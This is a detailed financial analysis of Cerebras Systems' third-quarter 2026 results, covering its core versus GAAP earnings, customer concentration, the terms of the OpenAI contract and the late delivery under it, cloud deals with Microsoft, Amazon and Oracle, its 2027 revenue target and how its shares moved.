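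The size of the analysts' forecast, a loss of 14 cents a share, shows that it was for adjusted rather than GAAP results. The GAAP loss of $161.2 million, or 67 cents a share, implies about 241 million shares, so a loss of 14 cents a share comes to about $34 million. This is close to the adjusted loss of $38.4 million that analysts expected, according to Reuters' *Cerebras shares surge as profit surprise, forecast raise ease AI spending worries* (2026). Stock-based compensation alone cost 64 cents a share, so analysts forecasting a GAAP loss of 14 cents would have had to expect either very little stock-based compensation or a large profit before deducting it.

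The proper comparison is therefore between an expected loss of 14 cents and a core profit of 12 cents, which makes the result 26 cents better than the forecast. The route from the core figure to the GAAP figure is short:

| | Amount | Per share, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| Core profit | $29.8 million | $0.12 |
| Stock-based compensation | −$155.1 million | −$0.64 |
| Customer-warrant amortization | −$36.4 million | −$0.15 |
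| GAAP net loss | −$161.2 million | −$0.67 |

The first three amounts add up to a loss of $161.7 million. The remaining $0.5 million is probably the profit on pass-through billing. That profit was $0.4 million in the second quarter.

The second-quarter loss of $2.98 per share is a poor basis for comparison because Cerebras calculated it from an average of only 151 million shares. Many of the shares did not exist until the listing in May, so the third quarter was the first with the full number throughout. The third-quarter average was about 241 million, well above the 215 million implied by the company's value on its first day of trading. Some employees' awards have probably become shares since then, which spreads any future profit over more shares.

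The 67-cent loss still matters, even though it is the wrong figure to compare with the forecast. Stock-based compensation was $155.1 million, equal to 67% of core revenue. It had been $9.6 million in the first quarter, before the listing, and $377.0 million in the second, which included the one-time charge. The third quarter should be a better guide to the continuing cost than either. At that rate, Cerebras would pay its employees about $620 million a year in shares. Part of the third-quarter expense may still relate to awards made before the listing, in which case the expense should decline as those awards finish vesting.

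### Where the core profit came from

Cerebras reported a core profit of $29.8 million, which Reuters called a "surprise profit". Analysts had expected a loss larger than the adjusted $10.9 million loss of a year earlier. The company's operating margin was −14%, which is a loss of about $32 million on core revenue of $230.9 million, so about $62 million must have come from something other than its operations.

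The GAAP accounts lead to nearly the same amount by another route. The operating loss was about $224 million and the net loss was $161.2 million. The difference is about $63 million of income from outside operations, after tax. The earlier quarters show how this income grew:

| | Core operating loss | Other income, after tax | Core net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | −$3.5 million | $1.0 million | −$2.5 million |
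| Second quarter | −$33.6 million | $26.7 million | −$6.9 million |
| Third quarter | about −$32 million to −$33 million | about $62 million to $63 million | $29.8 million |

The core operating loss was almost the same in the second and third quarters. The core net result improved by $36.7 million, almost entirely because other income increased.

Interest is the most likely source of the other income, judging by its size and timing. Cerebras held $8.6 billion at the end of June. The money from the offering arrived in the middle of the second quarter, so it earned interest for only about half of that quarter and for all of the third, which would explain why other income roughly doubled.

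The implied rate of return is also plausible. Income of $62 million a quarter, after interest on the company's own borrowing, is just under 3% a year on $8.6 billion. Cerebras recorded $38.6 million of non-cash interest expense in the first half of 2026, or about $19 million a quarter. If the third-quarter expense was similar, the company earned about $81 million before deducting it, or 3.8% a year, which is a reasonable return on bank deposits and short-term securities. A one-time gain could also have contributed, but it isn't needed to explain the income.

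Most of the surprise seems to come from this income too. Core profit was about $68 million better than the adjusted loss that analysts had forecast. If they used the company's forecast of a loss of about $52 million from operations, they must have expected only about $13 million of other income. Cerebras received nearly $50 million more than that. The better-than-forecast operating result accounts for the other $19 million or so, less than a third of the total.

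Analysts could have predicted much of the interest income, since the August accounts showed the cash balance and $27.0 million of other income from a quarter in which Cerebras had held the new money for only a few weeks. They may have left it out because they were focused on the chip and cloud businesses, or because Cerebras doesn't forecast it. The core operating loss is more useful to an investor judging those businesses.

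Interest income will also shrink as Cerebras spends its cash. At the rate estimated above, every $1 billion spent reduces it by nearly $10 million a quarter. The company was already considering further financing in November, according to Wheatley. Borrowing would pay for more capacity but would add interest expense. To stay profitable on the core measure as its cash runs down, Cerebras will have to reduce or end its operating loss.

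## Customers, the OpenAI contract and the Microsoft deal

Three customers provided 79% of Cerebras's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), a research university in Abu Dhabi, accounted for 38%, OpenAI for 34% and G42 for 7%. A year earlier, MBZUAI alone provided 70%. OpenAI matters most for the coming years because its contract makes up most of the backlog. Cerebras is already late in delivering the first part of that contract.

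### Two large buyers in place of one

Cerebras noted in its first-quarter filing that MBZUAI and G42 are related parties of each other under accounting rules. Counting them together makes sense because a policy change in Abu Dhabi could affect both. The table gives each customer's share of GAAP revenue.

| | First quarter 2025 | First quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBZUAI | 24% | 63% | 38% |
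| G42 | 64% | 11% | 7% |
| MBZUAI and G42 together | 88% | 74% | 45% |
| OpenAI | none | 9% | 34% |
| All other customers | 12% | 17% | 21% |
| All other customers, in dollars | about $12 million | about $33 million | about $44 million |

Cerebras depends less on any single buyer than it did in early 2026. The two Abu Dhabi customers accounted for about three quarters of its revenue then, and less than half in the third quarter. But most of the change came from OpenAI, whose payments added $16.9 million to revenue in the first quarter and about $72 million in the third. OpenAI accounts for about 95% of the growth in GAAP revenue from a year earlier. Without it, third-quarter revenue would have been about $139 million, compared with $136 million in the third quarter of 2025.

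The warrant deductions make the other customers look slightly weaker in that comparison. Core revenue from customers other than OpenAI grew by between 15% and 29%, depending on how much of the cloud warrant deduction relates to OpenAI, while total core revenue grew 70%.

The smaller customers are the best evidence that Cerebras's business is broadening. Revenue from them nearly quadrupled between early 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, although from a very low base. According to StorageNewsletter (2026), Cerebras announced new cloud capacity agreements in August with Cognition and Lovable, which make AI coding tools. The company also named as users the payments company Block, the design software maker Figma, the drug company GSK and the security company CrowdStrike, which runs language models on Cerebras machines to inspect business traffic for threats. Customers outside the big three together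 still brought in only about a fifth of Cerebras's revenue.

Relying on a few large customers can be expensive for Cerebras even when they keep buying. In December 2025 and April 2026, Cerebras gave G42 warrants to buy a total of 3.5 million shares at one cent each. G42 could exercise both warrants immediately and did. The shares were worth about $302 million when Cerebras granted the warrants, and it is deducting that sum from revenue over several years. *Cerebras Systems*, a company profile by Sacra, also attributed pressure on gross margin in early 2024 to volume discounts for G42. Cerebras needs a US export license or an exemption to ship machines abroad, so the US government could interrupt sales to Abu Dhabi even if customers there wanted more.

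Cerebras has diversified its customer base, but only narrowly, and the change may not last. If it delivers the OpenAI contract at roughly the agreed scale, OpenAI's share of revenue will probably exceed the 45% that now comes from the Abu Dhabi customers.

### What OpenAI agreed to buy

OpenAI and Cerebras signed their agreement in December 2025 and announced it on 14 January 2026. OpenAI committed to buy 750 megawatts of inference capacity, measured by the electricity the equipment can draw, in stages through 2028. The companies did not disclose a price. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026) reported a price of more than $10 billion, citing people familiar with the deal, but the figure usually given now is more than $20 billion.

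The service runs for three or four years, and OpenAI can extend it to a maximum of five. OpenAI also has an option on another 1,250 megawatts by the end of 2030, which would bring the total to 2,000.

At $20 billion for 750 megawatts, OpenAI would pay about $27 million per megawatt, or roughly $7 million to $9 million a year over a term of three or four years. At that rate, every 10 megawatts that starts a quarter late delays about $17 million to $22 million of revenue. OpenAI's share of third-quarter revenue, excluding pass-through costs and adding back some or all of the cloud warrant deduction, was about $55 million to $75 million. At the same rate, this suggests that OpenAI used roughly 25 to 45 megawatts on average during the quarter, or 3% to 6% of what it agreed to buy.

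The agreement also bars Cerebras from selling certain products and services to competitors of OpenAI that are named in the agreement but not in the first-quarter filing. Cerebras warned investors that this could keep it from working with leading AI companies. The restriction evidently allows deals with Amazon and Microsoft, but it may rule out sales to some of the other AI developers that would have the most use for very fast inference.

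### The loan and the warrant

OpenAI lent Cerebras about $1 billion in January 2026 to help pay for building the capacity OpenAI had ordered, and Cerebras may spend the money only on that. The loan carries 6% interest, which OpenAI waives under certain conditions, and is due by the end of 2032.

Cerebras can repay its loan from OpenAI by subtracting what it bills OpenAI for computing from the debt, so part of its revenue from OpenAI brings in no new cash. By the end of March, Cerebras had repaid $21.6 million this way and nothing in cash. That was more than the $16.9 million of revenue it recorded from OpenAI in the quarter, so OpenAI probably paid little or no new money for the computing it used.

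The loan also affects the income statement. Because OpenAI pays so far in advance, accounting rules require Cerebras to record interest on the arrangement, which came to $18.9 million in the first quarter. Cerebras adds the same amount to deferred revenue, so some of the interest that reduces profit now will later count as revenue from OpenAI, with no cash changing hands in either case.

Alongside the contract, OpenAI received a warrant for up to 33.4 million Cerebras shares at a price of almost zero. It earns the shares in stages:

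- 4.5 million when it made the loan, which happened in January 2026
- further batches as Cerebras delivers the 750 megawatts
- a batch when Cerebras reaches a set market value or OpenAI's payments reach a set total, whichever comes first
- the rest as Cerebras delivers capacity under the option for another 1,250 megawatts

At the 12 November closing price of $97.75, all 33.4 million shares would have been worth about $3.3 billion. At the end of 2025, Cerebras considered it probable that OpenAI would earn every batch except those tied to the option.

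The shares OpenAI earned by making the $1 billion loan were worth $366 million at the value Cerebras set when it granted the warrant. That would be very expensive for the loan alone, but it makes more sense as part of the price of winning the whole contract. At the time, Cerebras got nearly all its revenue from Abu Dhabi and was preparing to list its shares.

The warrant gives OpenAI a stake in Cerebras's success, because most of the shares depend on delivery and are worth more if the company does well. The loan also gives OpenAI some power over Cerebras. If the agreement ends for any reason other than a serious breach by OpenAI, OpenAI can take control of the account holding the loan money and may demand immediate repayment of the balance with interest. Cerebras could afford the repayment with the money it raised in May, but losing the contract would do it much more harm.

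### Late delivery

By November, Cerebras faced a real problem that it had warned about in its June filing. It had to deliver OpenAI's capacity in portions by set dates, across a specified number of data centers, and OpenAI could end some or all of the agreement if Cerebras missed the dates or the service failed too often.

According to a market blog, the quarterly report that Cerebras filed on 12 November sets out what happens if it delivers capacity to OpenAI late. Each portion of capacity, or tranche, has a delivery date. If Cerebras misses the date, it has 30 days to catch up before OpenAI starts to receive service credits, which reduce the fees OpenAI pays. Once a tranche is 90 days late, either company can cancel it. The blog is a weaker source than the filing, but its account fits the June warning.

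Credits began to accrue on 1 October, subject to adjustment for delays that the contract excuses. If they started as soon as the 30-day grace period ended, the capacity was due around the beginning of September. The right to cancel would then open around the end of November if the 90 days run from the due date, or around the end of December if they run from the end of the grace period.

Cerebras expects less than 5% of OpenAI's commitment to become cancellable in 2026. Five percent of 750 megawatts is about 38 megawatts, worth roughly $1 billion over the life of the contract. That may be as much capacity as OpenAI was using in the third quarter. The 5% is an estimate of the most OpenAI could cancel this year, and doesn't indicate what OpenAI will do or how much capacity will be delayed in 2027.

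The credits did not affect third-quarter results because they started on the first day of the fourth quarter. Cerebras will presumably deduct them from both core and GAAP revenue, since they are an ordinary price reduction and its definition of core revenue makes no exception for them. Their total cost is unclear because the rate and the number of late megawatts are unknown.

Chief executive Andrew Feldman said the first OpenAI capacity was behind schedule because contracts for data center space had come late, according to Sina Finance (2026). Reuters reported that he blamed industry-wide shortages of land and power and ruled out chip manufacturing problems. The next day, Eastmoney's *Cerebras联席CEO表示：与行业其他公司一样 其数据中心建设也出现了延迟* (2026) carried a similar remark, that Cerebras's data center construction was delayed, like that of other companies in the industry.

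The bottleneck is probably space and power. Feldman called data centers the constraint in June, and Cerebras would have had little reason to rent back its own machines if it were short of chips.

But industry-wide shortages don't fully explain why Cerebras missed dates it had agreed to. It also seems to have promised the capacity before it had secured most of the data center space. In the first half of 2026, after signing with OpenAI, it committed to leases on new data centers that would cost about $3.9 billion over their terms. It had only about $460 million left to pay on the leases already running at the end of March. Cerebras opened its inference cloud only in August 2024, and it lists its limited experience of finding and running data centers among the risks to its business.

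The cause of the delays may also affect how much Cerebras owes in credits. It could owe less if the contract excuses delays caused by a landlord or a power company, but the credits would be harder to avoid if Cerebras signed its leases too late.

Because of the delay, OpenAI may have needed more fast capacity than Cerebras had running, which would be another explanation for the autumn report that OpenAI was using Nvidia chips for its Ultrafast mode. That would be better for Cerebras than losing its lead in speed, but it would still give Nvidia time to win the work before Cerebras's new sites open.

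OpenAI has reasons not to cancel. Fast capacity is scarce, the late tranches should still arrive, and OpenAI would presumably give up the shares tied to any capacity it cancels. It could instead use its right to cancel to ask for a lower price. A cancellation would be harder on Cerebras, because its data center leases are difficult to end and often run longer than its customers' contracts. Cerebras would need another customer for the space, though it might find one quickly at present.

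### Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle

Cerebras announced a cloud agreement with Microsoft alongside its third-quarter results. The companies had signed it in October. Feldman told analysts and CNBC that he expected revenue to begin in the first quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cerebras Core Revenue Beats Forecasts as Microsoft Deal Could Add 2027 Sales* (2026). Cerebras plans to give details next year. It has not yet disclosed how much Microsoft has agreed to buy, whether there is a minimum, or whose data centers will house the machines.

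Customers could buy Cerebras's service through Microsoft's online marketplace before October, but a marketplace listing commits neither company to much. The new agreement is probably more substantial, though any estimate of its value would be a guess.

Cerebras and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, agreed on binding terms in March 2026 and signed the full contract in June. AWS will lease Cerebras systems for several years and install them in its own data centers, with options to buy more. The companies plan to offer a joint service through Bedrock, Amazon's platform for using AI models, starting in early 2027.

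Amazon negotiated commitments from Cerebras on price and exclusivity, and a guaranteed minimum amount of manufacturing capacity for AWS. Cerebras carries much of the risk of preparing for AWS's orders. Large orders may leave it with less to sell to others, but AWS is free to order nothing beyond the first lease, which could leave Cerebras with more manufacturing capacity and inventory than it needs.

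Amazon's warrant lets it buy 2.7 million Cerebras shares at $100 each. A tenth of the warrant vested immediately, and the rest vests as AWS's payments to Cerebras reach set totals within five years. Cerebras shares traded above $200 in June but were at $97.75 on 12 November, when Amazon would have gained nothing by exercising the warrant. It has until June 2033 to do so. Cerebras must still deduct the warrant's much higher June value from its GAAP revenue, because accounting rules fix that value at the grant date.

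Oracle has also signed with Cerebras and plans to offer a service in 2027. Its commitment is no clearer than Microsoft's.

The three deals could help Cerebras more than their size suggests. AWS will supply the buildings and electricity for Cerebras's machines, so Cerebras can deliver them without waiting for its own data centers. If Microsoft and Oracle do the same, Cerebras could get around its main constraint. All three cloud companies also have sales teams and existing contracts with many of the businesses that Cerebras would otherwise have to win one at a time.

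### A backlog that hardly grew

Cerebras's backlog grew from $25.0 billion at the end of March to $25.4 billion at the end of June and $26.1 billion at the end of September. Wheatley argued that such a small increase does little to settle concerns that the new deals are fairly small.

The increase in the backlog slightly understates new business, because Cerebras removes revenue from the backlog as it earns it. Even if all of its third-quarter revenue came out of the backlog, Cerebras added only about $0.9 billion of new commitments. That is less than a twentieth of the OpenAI contract, but about as much as the revenue the company expects for all of 2026.

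The September backlog excludes Microsoft's contract, which the companies signed in October. It may also exclude Oracle's, which Wheatley described as recent. The year-end backlog will be the first useful indication of the size of the Microsoft deal.

Amazon's contract is harder to reconcile with the backlog. The companies signed it in June, but Cerebras added no more than about $0.6 billion to its backlog that quarter from all new contracts, unless existing ones shrank. US accounting rules treat lease income separately from other revenue from customers, so if Cerebras accounts for the agreement as a lease, the rent may not be in the backlog at all. The contract may also include options or services that Amazon pays for only when it uses them, which the backlog excludes. A cloud company's contract with no minimum could bring Cerebras a great deal of revenue or very little, so investors have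 good reason to value it below a firm order.

Small cloud customers need space in the same data centers that Cerebras is struggling to open for OpenAI. This undercuts Wheatley's other suggestion, that customers besides OpenAI don't have to wait so long because much of the backlog belongs to OpenAI. Buyers who install machines on their own sites don't need that space, which supports Feldman's hope of selling more hardware while GPUs are scarce.

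If OpenAI's commitment is a little over $20 billion, it makes up about four fifths of the backlog. Some of the backlog is pass-through revenue that will bring almost no profit. *OpenAI Spending Worries Overshadow Cerebras* (Prior, 2026) reports that in early December the OpenAI relationship was still affecting the share price more than any technology partnership, including a new one with Nvidia.

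In its June filing, Cerebras expected to recognize only 16% of the $25.0 billion, about $4 billion, in the two years to March 2028. It expected to recognize another 45%, or $11.3 billion, in the next two years and the remaining $9.8 billion after March 2030. Cerebras made that estimate before OpenAI's credits began to accrue, and any further delay would push more of the revenue into the later years.

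## The forecasts for the fourth quarter and 2027

On 12 November Cerebras forecast core revenue of $310 million to $330 million for the fourth quarter, above the $271.2 million that analysts expected, according to 第一财经. It raised its full-year 2026 forecast to between $940 million and $960 million, and said revenue would triple in 2027. The fourth-quarter increase comes from selling machines, while the 2027 target depends mainly on data centers that have not opened yet.

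### What changed since August

| Core figures | August forecast | November forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter, revenue | about $269 million (implied) | $310–330 million |
| Fourth quarter, gross margin | about 42% (implied) | 47% to 49% |
| Fourth quarter, operating margin | about −26% (implied) | −1% to 1% |
| Full year 2026, revenue | $880–890 million | $940–960 million |
| Full year 2026, gross margin | 41% to 43% | 42% to 44% |
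| Full year 2026, operating margin | −19% to −17% | −10% to −8% |

Cerebras gave no separate fourth-quarter forecast in August. The implied figures are its full-year forecast minus its first-half results and third-quarter forecast, using the midpoint of each range.

Cerebras raised the midpoint of its full-year revenue forecast by $65 million, from $885 million to $950 million. About $16 million of the increase comes from beating its own third-quarter forecast, and the other $49 million comes from a higher forecast for the fourth quarter.

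The margin forecasts were also better than expected. Analysts had predicted a fourth-quarter core gross margin of 41.2%, and the third-quarter figure was 41%, according to 金融界's *Cerebras(CBRS.US)业绩及指引双双超预期* (2026), a Chinese report on a note by Morgan Stanley analyst Joseph Moore. Cerebras expects its margin to rise about seven points from the third quarter to the fourth.

The annual margin forecasts look cautious next to the quarterly ones, and Cerebras may have left itself some room. If it meets its fourth-quarter forecast, its core gross margin for 2026 will be between 44% and 45% and its core operating margin between −8% and −7%, both at or above the top of their annual ranges.

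At the middle of its fourth-quarter ranges, Cerebras would break even on operations, with core gross profit and core operating expenses both at about $154 million. Those expenses were about $128 million in the third quarter, so the company evidently expects them to rise by a fifth. This suggests that it only postponed some of the spending it saved in the third quarter.

### Hardware makes up for the cloud

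Finance chief Bob Komin told analysts that cloud revenue would be about the same in the fourth quarter as in the third, because the larger additions to data center capacity start in the middle of 2027. He said pricing and demand were not the reason, according to 华尔街见闻's *Cerebras电话会* (2026), a Chinese account of the conference call. If cloud revenue stays at about $145 million, hardware has to supply the rest:

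**$310–330 million − $145 million = $165–185 million**

That is about twice the third quarter's $86.0 million. It would be well above the previous high of about $120 million, which Cerebras reached in the last quarter of 2025.

Komin's June forecast of falling hardware revenue assumed that most new machines would go into Cerebras's own cloud. With too few data centers ready, the company can sell more machines to customers who have their own buildings. The higher forecast therefore reflects good demand for the machines, but also problems in the cloud business. The August forecast relied on new data centers opening on time. If it included any growth in fourth-quarter cloud revenue, hardware revenue must now be more than $49 million ahead of the old plan.

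New hardware orders, including Oracle's, start shipping in the fourth quarter and continue at least through the first half of 2027, 金融界 reported. Cerebras was halfway through the quarter when it issued the forecast and presumably already had most of the orders. The main risk is a delay in finishing a customer's building, which can push the revenue into January.

Hardware sales are also a weaker basis for forecasting later quarters. A cloud customer with a take-or-pay contract keeps paying for years, while a customer who has bought a machine doesn't have to buy another. Moore similarly said that Cerebras's near-term growth would depend more on its less predictable business.

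The 48% margin forecast is surprising given how much hardware revenue it includes. If hardware earned 32% on $175 million of revenue, in line with Komin's June forecast, the cloud business would need a margin of about 67% to bring the total to 48%, above even the company's long-term target of about 60%. If the cloud earned 50%, hardware would have to earn about 46%.

Cerebras therefore seems to be selling the new machines at much better prices. Moore attributed the faster improvement in margins to the expiry of early, low-priced hardware agreements and better terms on new cloud business. Cerebras may also pay less for the machines it rents back from a customer. In August, management expected that cost to ease somewhat in the fourth quarter, according to Zhitongcaijing's *Cerebras Systems (CBRS.US) Q2 Conference Call* (2026).

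All these forecasts leave out the customer warrants. If Cerebras deducts 20% of the machines' price for warrants, as it did in the third quarter, GAAP hardware revenue will be about $35 million lower than the core figure.

### The arithmetic of tripling

Three times the 2026 forecast is about $2.85 billion, just under the analysts' consensus of $2.92 billion for 2027. Revenue of $2.85 billion would average about $710 million a quarter, more than twice the fourth-quarter forecast of $320 million. To reach that total at a steady growth rate, revenue would have to rise by about 35% every quarter, and it would pass $1 billion in the last quarter of 2027.

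The minimum 2027 revenue implied by Cerebras's target has risen from about $2.65 billion to $2.85 billion, although the target's wording is slightly weaker. In August, Komin planned to "more than triple revenue in 2027", according to Cerebras, while in November the company spoke only of tripling it. The minimum rose because the 2026 figure to be tripled has gone up, so the change of wording alone doesn't show that expectations have fallen.

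Revenue is unlikely to grow steadily in 2027, since most of the new cloud capacity arrives in the second half. Suppose, for illustration, that Cerebras sells $175 million of hardware each quarter, or $700 million for the year, and that cloud revenue is $145 million in the first quarter and $200 million in the second. To reach total revenue of $2.85 billion, it would need about $900 million of cloud revenue in each of the last two quarters. At the OpenAI contract's approximate price of $7 million to $9 million per megawatt a year, that would require an average of 400 to 540 megawatts running from July to December.

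Moore expects about 500 megawatts of cloud capacity to be in service in the second half of 2027. That would be roughly enough if all of it were running in July. If it came online gradually and averaged 300 megawatts over the half-year, Cerebras would have to sell $1.2 billion to $1.5 billion of hardware in 2027, about twice as much as in the example.

Morgan Stanley has already cut its forecast of 2027 cloud revenue because of the delays, but it raised its forecast of total core revenue from $2.88 billion to $3.0 billion. Its forecast of hardware revenue must therefore have risen by more than $120 million.

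Cerebras also needs revenue from outside its March backlog. In June it expected to recognize about $4 billion of that backlog in the two years to March 2028. Its results and forecasts for that period add up to about $3.6 billion through the end of 2027, and the first quarter of 2028 would probably add at least $1 billion more, so more than half a billion dollars would have to come from other contracts. The cloud companies are the obvious source, because the September backlog excludes the new agreements with Microsoft and Oracle, and management said in August that the backlog contained nothing from AWS, according to 华尔街见闻.

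### How much capacity is running

Cerebras has contracts for about 700 megawatts of data center capacity due by the end of 2027, up from more than 600 in August. It did not say on the November call how much of this is already running.

Cloud revenue allows a rough estimate of capacity. Core cloud revenue was $144.9 million in the third quarter, or about $580 million a year. At the OpenAI price, that would correspond to 65 to 87 megawatts, around a tenth of the contracted total. The true figure could be lower, because smaller customers may pay more per megawatt and some of the revenue comes from services such as software support. It could also be higher if some machines were idle or had only just started running.

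The 700 megawatts appear to be gross capacity, according to InTickers' *Cerebras Systems Inc. (CBRS) Stock Analysis*, which normally includes electricity for cooling and other building equipment. If these used a fifth, 560 megawatts would be left for the computers. OpenAI alone has ordered 750 megawatts through 2028, so Cerebras will need more sites even if every current project opens on time.

More than three quarters of the new capacity will be outside the United States. Sites in Canada, France and Norway are due to open soon. Cerebras has signed for more space in Norway and Finland, and is close to signing for its first South American data center, in São Paulo.

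Local opposition may make some American sites harder to build. In December, Feldman blamed talk of AI doom for turning small towns against data centers (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Shouldn’t be allowed to talk in public’*). This opposition could be one reason for building abroad, though Cerebras may also have gone wherever it could find power soonest.

Chief executive Andrew Feldman told analysts that Cerebras was waiting for "land, power, shell". The shell is the building before anyone installs the computing equipment. A site can't earn revenue until all three are ready, so a late power connection can leave a finished building full of machines idle.

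SambaNova, a rival maker of inference chips, is selling air-cooled machines for existing telecom and rented data centers because new AI data centers take too long to build, according to *AI data centers delays push inference chips into existing sites* (Anthony, 2026). This supports Feldman's claim that the shortage affects the whole industry. It also means some customers who want inference capacity quickly can buy it from a competitor without waiting for a new building.

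### Chips, memory and new machines

Cerebras is expanding production with Flex and Sanmina, which build electronic equipment for other companies. It expects to end 2026 with more than ten times the manufacturing capacity it had at the start of the year, and to add factories in 2027. Capacity is growing faster than revenue, which Cerebras plans to triple, because the company has to build cloud machines before it can earn revenue from them. Going from about 75 megawatts in operation to 500 would take nearly seven times as many machines of the current kind.

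The wafers come from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for most of the industry. The next Cerebras processor uses TSMC's 5-nanometer process, which is no longer its most advanced, so Cerebras probably faces less competition for production than the makers of the newest GPUs. Feldman also said that yields, the share of wafers that are usable, were very high. Cerebras still depends on TSMC's deliveries, because it can't use extra assembly lines without wafers.

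Cerebras has a clearer advantage in memory. GPUs rely on separate memory chips called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which are scarce, and Feldman expects the shortage and the resulting price increases to last until 2028. The wafer-scale engine needs no HBM, so the shortage should raise competitors' costs more than Cerebras's.

Cerebras introduced its CS-4 system in August. It has three WSE-3 Turbo processors, which together can perform 750 million billion calculations a second (750 petaflops), according to Zhitongcaijing (2026). Cerebras planned to begin shipments in the third quarter. In November, 金融界 reported that shipments had started, while 证券时报 said the machine was about to enter volume production. Both reports can be true if Cerebras has shipped only a small number so far.

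The CS-5 will follow in early summer 2027. Cerebras sent its processor design to TSMC on 15 June 2026 and had working chips running AI models in a test system less than five months later. Cerebras expects the CS-5 to perform twice as well as the CS-4 and to generate up to 10,000 tokens a second for one user, 24/7 Wall St. reported. The first machines will arrive around the time the larger data centers open. If the CS-5 is ready on time, Cerebras could get more computing from the same buildings, but any problem with the new machine could make the 2027 target harder to meet.

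### More output from each megawatt

With electricity and buildings in short supply, Cerebras can also raise revenue by getting more out of its existing capacity. Its main attempt to do this is an arrangement with AMD in which GPUs process the prompts and wafers generate the answers. According to AMD (2026), Cerebras planned to install AMD's Helios racks in its own data centers and offer the joint service there first, in the second half of 2026.

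By November the combination was handling real customer work. Cerebras expects a gain of up to fivefold for the same amount of electricity, but the actual gain depends on the length of the prompts and answers.

Feldman argued in August that higher output without a loss of speed means more revenue from each system. That should be true for customers who pay by the token, as long as there is enough demand. If output rose fivefold and the price of a token fell by half, revenue per megawatt would be two and a half times as high. The benefit is less certain with a customer like OpenAI that reserves capacity for a fixed term. Unless the contract price depends on output, OpenAI would get most of the extra tokens, and Cerebras would gain only when it negotiated the next contract.

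The AMD arrangement also weakens Cerebras's memory advantage, because AMD's GPUs use HBM, which is scarce. Cerebras can keep making wafers during the shortage, but the more it relies on GPUs to process prompts, the more its costs and deliveries depend on HBM.

### Paying for the capacity

Cerebras held $8.6 billion at the end of June. It also has an $850 million credit line, which it arranged in April, according to GamesBeat's *Cerebras reports revenue up 92% and $14M net loss in first quarter*.

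Past spending gives a very rough idea of how much capacity that money will buy. Cerebras spent about $930 million on property and equipment in 2025 and the first half of 2026, or $11 million to $14 million for each of the 65 to 87 megawatts estimated above. That figure could be too high, because some of the money paid for capacity that hasn't opened yet, or too low, because Cerebras rents some of the machines now in use. At that rate, adding another 425 megawatts would cost about $4.5 billion to $6 billion, not counting rent.

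Cerebras could therefore probably pay for the capacity it needs in 2027 without raising more money, but it could not easily pay for much more capacity than that. Komin said the company was negotiating for gigawatts of capacity, and a single gigawatt would cost $11 billion to $14 billion at the same rate. This would explain why Feldman told analysts in November that Cerebras was evaluating its financing options, though the company did not announce a specific loan or share sale.

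The shift toward hardware sales helps cash flow as well as revenue, because buyers pay around the time of delivery, while a machine in Cerebras's cloud takes years to earn back its cost.

### Can Cerebras reach the target?

Cerebras has beaten the middle of its own revenue forecast by 7% or 8% in each of the past two quarters. It has customers for its machines and says it has the materials to make them. Komin also said the sales pipeline (possible deals under discussion) had grown far more than tenfold in the past few months. A pipeline is much weaker evidence than signed orders, but together with the hardware forecast it suggests the company will have buyers for more machines if the data centers are late.

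Feldman expects Cerebras's speed to protect that demand. GPUs can answer faster if they serve fewer users at once, but each token then costs more. He said Cerebras becomes clearly cheaper above about 250 to 300 tokens a second per user, and that GPUs are technically unable to match it at 800 to 2,000. He also denied a rumor that Cerebras's machines could not run OpenAI's Astra models. Feldman is promoting his own company's product, but the growth in hardware orders suggests that at least some large buyers find his claims convincing.

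The main argument against the target is timing. Morgan Stanley had already called execution "the key debate" in August (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). At that time, Moore expected the first OpenAI capacity to be fully running in early 2027, but by November he expected most of the new capacity to open from mid-2027. Cerebras says it will catch up with the contract in the second half, but it would have to do so while opening several times as much capacity as it has ever run, partly in countries where it is new.

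If 400 megawatts opened three months late, Cerebras would lose $670 million to $890 million of 2027 revenue at the OpenAI price, or between a quarter and a third of the target. Hardware sales could make up some of that, but customers also need buildings and power for the machines they buy.

Most of the delayed revenue would probably move into 2028, unless OpenAI canceled the late capacity. Moore left his 2028 forecast almost unchanged, at $6.67 billion, which fits this view. Cerebras expects OpenAI's credits for late delivery to have little effect on revenue or margins, because it will spread them over the rest of the contract.

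The 2027 target looks reachable, but probably only if hardware sales stay well above their fourth-quarter level or most of the large sites open by early summer. Moore still recommended buying the shares but became more cautious about the company's long-term growth. He valued the shares at $330 if capacity opens early and hardware demand is stronger than expected, and at $40 if the delays continue, the machines are underused and hardware demand is weak.

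## How the shares moved, from 12 November to early December

Cerebras shares closed at $108.72 on 13 November, 11.2% above their last close before the results. The 17% rise reported in headlines came mostly from trading outside regular hours. Two weeks later, the shares had lost the whole gain. On 1 December they rose 17.3%, to about $116.77, after Cerebras and Nvidia announced a partnership.

### From the evening quotes to Friday's close

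Cerebras published its results on Thursday, 12 November, after the Nasdaq's regular session, which runs from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. in New York. The stock's gains that evening were provisional, because the official gain for a day is the change from one 4 p.m. close to the next. Few investors trade outside the regular session, so a small number of orders can move the price a long way.

| New York time | Price | Change from $97.75 | Kind of price |
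|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday, 4 p.m. | $97.75 | | Close |
| Thursday, 4:12 p.m. | about $109 | +12% | Late trading |
| Thursday evening | about $115 | almost +18% | Late trading |
| Friday, early morning | about $114 | about +17% | Probably before the opening |
| Friday, shortly before 9:30 a.m. | $109.63 | +12% | Before the opening |
| Friday, 9:34 a.m. | above $115 | more than +18% | Regular session |
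| Friday's high | $120.44 | +23% | Regular session |
| Friday, 4 p.m. | $108.72 | +11.2% | Close |

The earliest figure, a 12% after-hours gain, comes from 每日经济新闻's *Cerebras Systems盘后上涨12%* (2026), and Wheatley reported the gain of almost 18% later that evening. Reuters wrote that the shares "surged about 17% on Friday", but the photograph with the story is time-stamped 6:59 a.m., so the figure probably dates from before the opening. Four minutes into the regular session, the shares were up more than 18%, according to 每日经济新闻's *AI芯片公司Cerebras大涨超18%* (2026), but they didn't stay that high.

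Griffin (2026), in *Cerebras Systems (NASDAQ:CBRS) Shares Climb 11.2% on Earnings Beat*, gave $108.72 as the last price on Friday but described the trading as mid-day. InTickers gave the same price on Sunday, when the market was shut, so it was almost certainly Friday's close.

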